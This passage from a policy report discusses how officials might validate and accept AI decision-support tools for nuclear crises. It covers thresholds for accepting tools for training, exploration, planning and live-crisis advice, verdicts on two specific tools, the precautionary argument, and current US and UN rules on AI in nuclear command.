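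Exploratory analysis can be useful even when prediction is impossible. Suppose the main unknowns are how much the rival values an island and how strongly it believes a threat. An analyst divides each into ten levels, runs all 100 combinations and finds that the threat fails in 38. The combinations aren't equally likely, so this doesn't mean the threat has a 38 per cent chance of failing. But 30 of the failures occur at the three highest levels of the island's value, where the threat fails however strongly the rival believes it. A planner would then know to ask intelligence analysts how much the rival values the island, and could look for an alternative that also works at those levels.

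The analysis can still mislead if the model leaves out a relevant factor. For example, if an ally has secretly promised to help the rival, all 100 results may be wrong. A reviewer can ask specialists which factors are missing, add the most plausible ones and check whether the pattern remains.

This approach fits the existing instruction, under which validation is a matter of degree and is judged by the intended use. An official could therefore accredit a model for exploration even if it had failed at prediction.

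### Minimum evidence for four uses

The table applies the same idea to four uses of crisis tools. The official should set the exact thresholds in the accreditation plan before testing begins.

| Use | Minimum evidence | Result that means refusal | Event that ends acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Officers who trained with the tool do better in a new exercise than officers who trained without it, as judged by instructors who don't know which is which | Officers learn a false lesson, such as that opponents never make concessions | A new model version, new instructions or a new learning goal |
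| Exploring scenarios | Planners with the tool find more feasible possibilities than planners helped by another human team | The tool adds no feasible ideas, or users treat its counts as probabilities | A new model version or new instructions, or use of the results to rank options |
| Peacetime planning | Sound data, stable advice, forecasts on new cases that beat current practice, recovery of known effects, and a trial with planted errors | The tool does no better than current practice, or its advice changes when someone rewords the prompt | Any change to the model, instructions or data, or a fall in accuracy below the agreed limit |
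| Advice in a live crisis | Everything required for planning, plus results from comparable crises and timed exercises with the staff who would use it | Any of this evidence is missing | Any change at all, an unexplained error, or a crisis unlike the test cases |

Acceptance also ends when the use changes. If a planner copies a result from an exploration session into a war plan and adds a percentage, the original approval no longer covers the result.

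No developer can currently meet the standard for advice in a live crisis, because there have been too few comparable crises to test a tool against. An official could still approve a tool for narrow tasks that have checkable answers. For example, evaluators can test whether software correctly detects that three reports cite the same broadcast, and if it passes, staff could use it for that task during a crisis. The approval wouldn't cover recommending what to do about the reports.

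When the developer updates a tool, the buyer can keep using the accepted version while evaluators test the new one. Software can repeat the stability tests quickly, but the comparisons with people will take longer.

### Verdicts on two tools

These verdicts apply to the Fordow delay model as Meng published it, and to simulated players like those in the published studies.

| Use | Fordow delay model | Simulated player |
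|---|---|---|
| Training | Refuse, except as an exercise in finding faults in a model | Accept for filling empty seats, with a specialist present to correct mistakes |
| Exploring scenarios | Refuse | Accept on trial, provided it adds feasible ideas |
| Peacetime planning | Refuse | Refuse as a forecast of an opponent's behaviour |
| Advice in a live crisis | Refuse | Refuse |

The Fordow model is unsuitable even for exploration, because its training penalty pushes the predictions for different choices together, and a planner explores to see how those predictions differ. The mixed labels rule it out for planning, and no diplomatic outcome supports the claimed window. Meng could fix some of this by removing the penalty, publishing the code and limiting the output to physical damage. If the model then matched physical experiments, an official might accept it for exploring how damage varies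 with ground conditions. Accepting it for that use would not support claims about rebuilding or negotiation.

A simulated player is easier to justify because a game can be useful even if the opponent is unrealistic. But the instructor needs to know how it tends to play. Payne's models never chose a concession, so a student who played only against them might conclude that offering an opponent a way out is pointless. To counter that, the instructor could take over the simulated government for a few turns and accept an offer from the student.

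Planners who use the player for exploration should run it with several sets of instructions and at least two models, and record the possibilities without percentages. The verdict on planning could change if a current model passed the comparison with experts and the official accepted experts as stand-ins for real leaders for that plan.

### Would human advisers pass the same tests?

Supporters of these tools can reasonably object that human advisers would fail too. Advisers sometimes change their answers when someone rewords a question, and none has a long record of predicting nuclear crises. A buyer should therefore compare the tool with current practice on the same cases, giving both the same information and time.

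Suppose evaluators have 200 cases with known answers. The tool and the staff are both right in 120 and both wrong in 30. The tool alone is right in 30, and the staff alone are right in 20. The tool scores 75 per cent and the staff 70 per cent, but only the 50 cases on which they differ help show which is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about 20 per cent of the time. At these rates, the evaluators would need about 780 cases for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

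The evaluators should also examine which mistakes the tool and the staff each make. A tool that finds more duplicate reports but misses an offer of talks could score higher than the staff and still do more harm. Because staff will normally use the tool, the evaluators also need a third group in which staff work with it.

Evaluators can fairly compare a tool with an adviser on checking sources, forecasting conventional disputes, listing feasible options and saving time, but not on judging which recommendation would have prevented a nuclear war or how a particular leader would have answered an offer that nobody made. Neither has passed a test of those judgments, so the lack of a test result is no reason to replace one with the other.

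Human advisers may have an advantage over a single tool because they make different mistakes from one another. If five advisers judge independently and each is wrong 30 per cent of the time, a majority will be wrong about 16 per cent of the time. If all five follow one tool with the same error rate, the majority will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. Real advisers read many of the same reports, so the gap is smaller in practice. A leader can preserve some of the benefit by collecting advisers' written views before anyone sees the tool's output.

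### The precautionary argument

Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations. He warns that small errors could spread through connected systems, and that people under stress could trust those systems too readily. Because the consequences could be catastrophic, he wants leaders to examine the risks thoroughly and prohibit uses whose combined effects are too dangerous.

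The argument is very strong when the benefit is small. Suppose a tool saves staff time worth 1 point per crisis, and a nuclear war would do a million points of harm. The tool is worth using only if its chance of causing a war is below one in a million per crisis. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, an evaluator would need about three million independent crises in which the tool caused no war.

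The calculation changes if the tool might also prevent wars. Suppose the chance of nuclear war in a crisis is 1 per cent and the tool would prevent a quarter of those wars. It would reduce the overall risk if it caused a new war in fewer than 0.25 per cent of crises. The harm a war would do no longer affects the answer, because it is the same for a war prevented as for a war caused. An evaluator would still need about 1,200 crises without a failure to show that the tool was safe enough, but refusing the tool could also be the more dangerous choice.

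Shanahan also describes the standard of accuracy and reliability in nuclear operations as "absolute". No human or machine meets such a standard, as the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 showed. If officials applied it consistently, they would have to switch off their existing warning systems.

Current practice has a longer record than any new tool. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. That is weak evidence of safety, because even if the annual risk had been constant, the record would be compatible at 95 per cent confidence with a risk as high as 3.6 per cent a year. It is still stronger evidence than a developer can offer for a tool that has never been used in a crisis, and officials can adopt a tool later if better evidence appears.

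Precaution therefore justifies refusing AI recommendations in a live crisis, but not refusing every use of AI. Shanahan accepts that AI may add clear value with minimal risk in some areas, such as weapon safety and scientific research. An exploration tool on an isolated network can also do only limited harm, provided nobody passes its results on as forecasts.

His concern about combined effects should change how officials accept tools. If each of ten tools independently distorts 2 per cent of briefings, about 18 per cent will contain at least one distortion. Officials who review the tools one at a time would miss this combined rate. Manual 5000.102 requires a check that the different assumptions of combined models don't produce wrong results together, and a buyer of crisis tools could adopt the same requirement.

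### Laws, pledges and resolutions

As of November 2026, no nuclear pledge, US law or UN resolution on AI in nuclear command specifically requires anyone to validate decision-support tools. Defense Department Instruction 5000.61, a general rule about models, comes closer, but it binds only that department and not the White House staff, the CIA or other governments.

The main US law on the subject is section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, a short statement of policy that AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* lists under the title "Sense of Congress". According to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal law, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", which include "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The policy statement does not require testing. It mentions "validation of communications from command authorities",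 but this means confirming that an order is genuine, not testing a model.

The defence act for 2026 includes a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, which LawAI counts among the act's notable provisions. If the department applies the framework to nuclear decision-support tools, it could become a way to validate them.

Congress is considering stronger rules for 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association, it would also set criteria for verifying, validating and testing autonomous weapons and military AI, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The bill would test performance in "realistic operational environments", which is more suitable for drones than for tools that advise on nuclear threats. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand (U.S. Senate,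 2026) would class uses of AI related to nuclear command, control and communications as "high-consequence", a category that could cover decision support.

None of this is law yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its defence bill in July, while the Senate has not taken up the committee's version. Staff are negotiating a compromise, but both bills will expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027. If they expire, similar language would probably return, because Senator Jack Reed, whose bill with Chris Coons supplied most of the Senate text on AI, is in line to chair the committee in the next Congress.

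The nuclear-armed states' pledges are voluntary and concern human control. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia reported that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear field. India repeated its commitment at the United Nations in October, according to *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026).

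An international validation standard would face opposition. In 2024 Russia objected to including terms such as "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" in international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't clearly define them. Any useful standard would need most of these ideas, but negotiators could replace the broad terms with specific tests.

General Assembly resolutions are political recommendations, even when strongly worded. The December 2025 resolution on nuclear command demanded "human control and oversight" over systems that include AI, but no nuclear-armed state supported it. A broader resolution on military AI passed the same day by 167 votes to 5 and set up informal discussions in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States voted against the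 broader resolution, although it was not one of the two states that had opposed an earlier text in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

Diplomacy in 2026 has not filled the gap. The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes. In November a UN committee approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the text explicitly excludes military uses and that the General Assembly will consider it in December.
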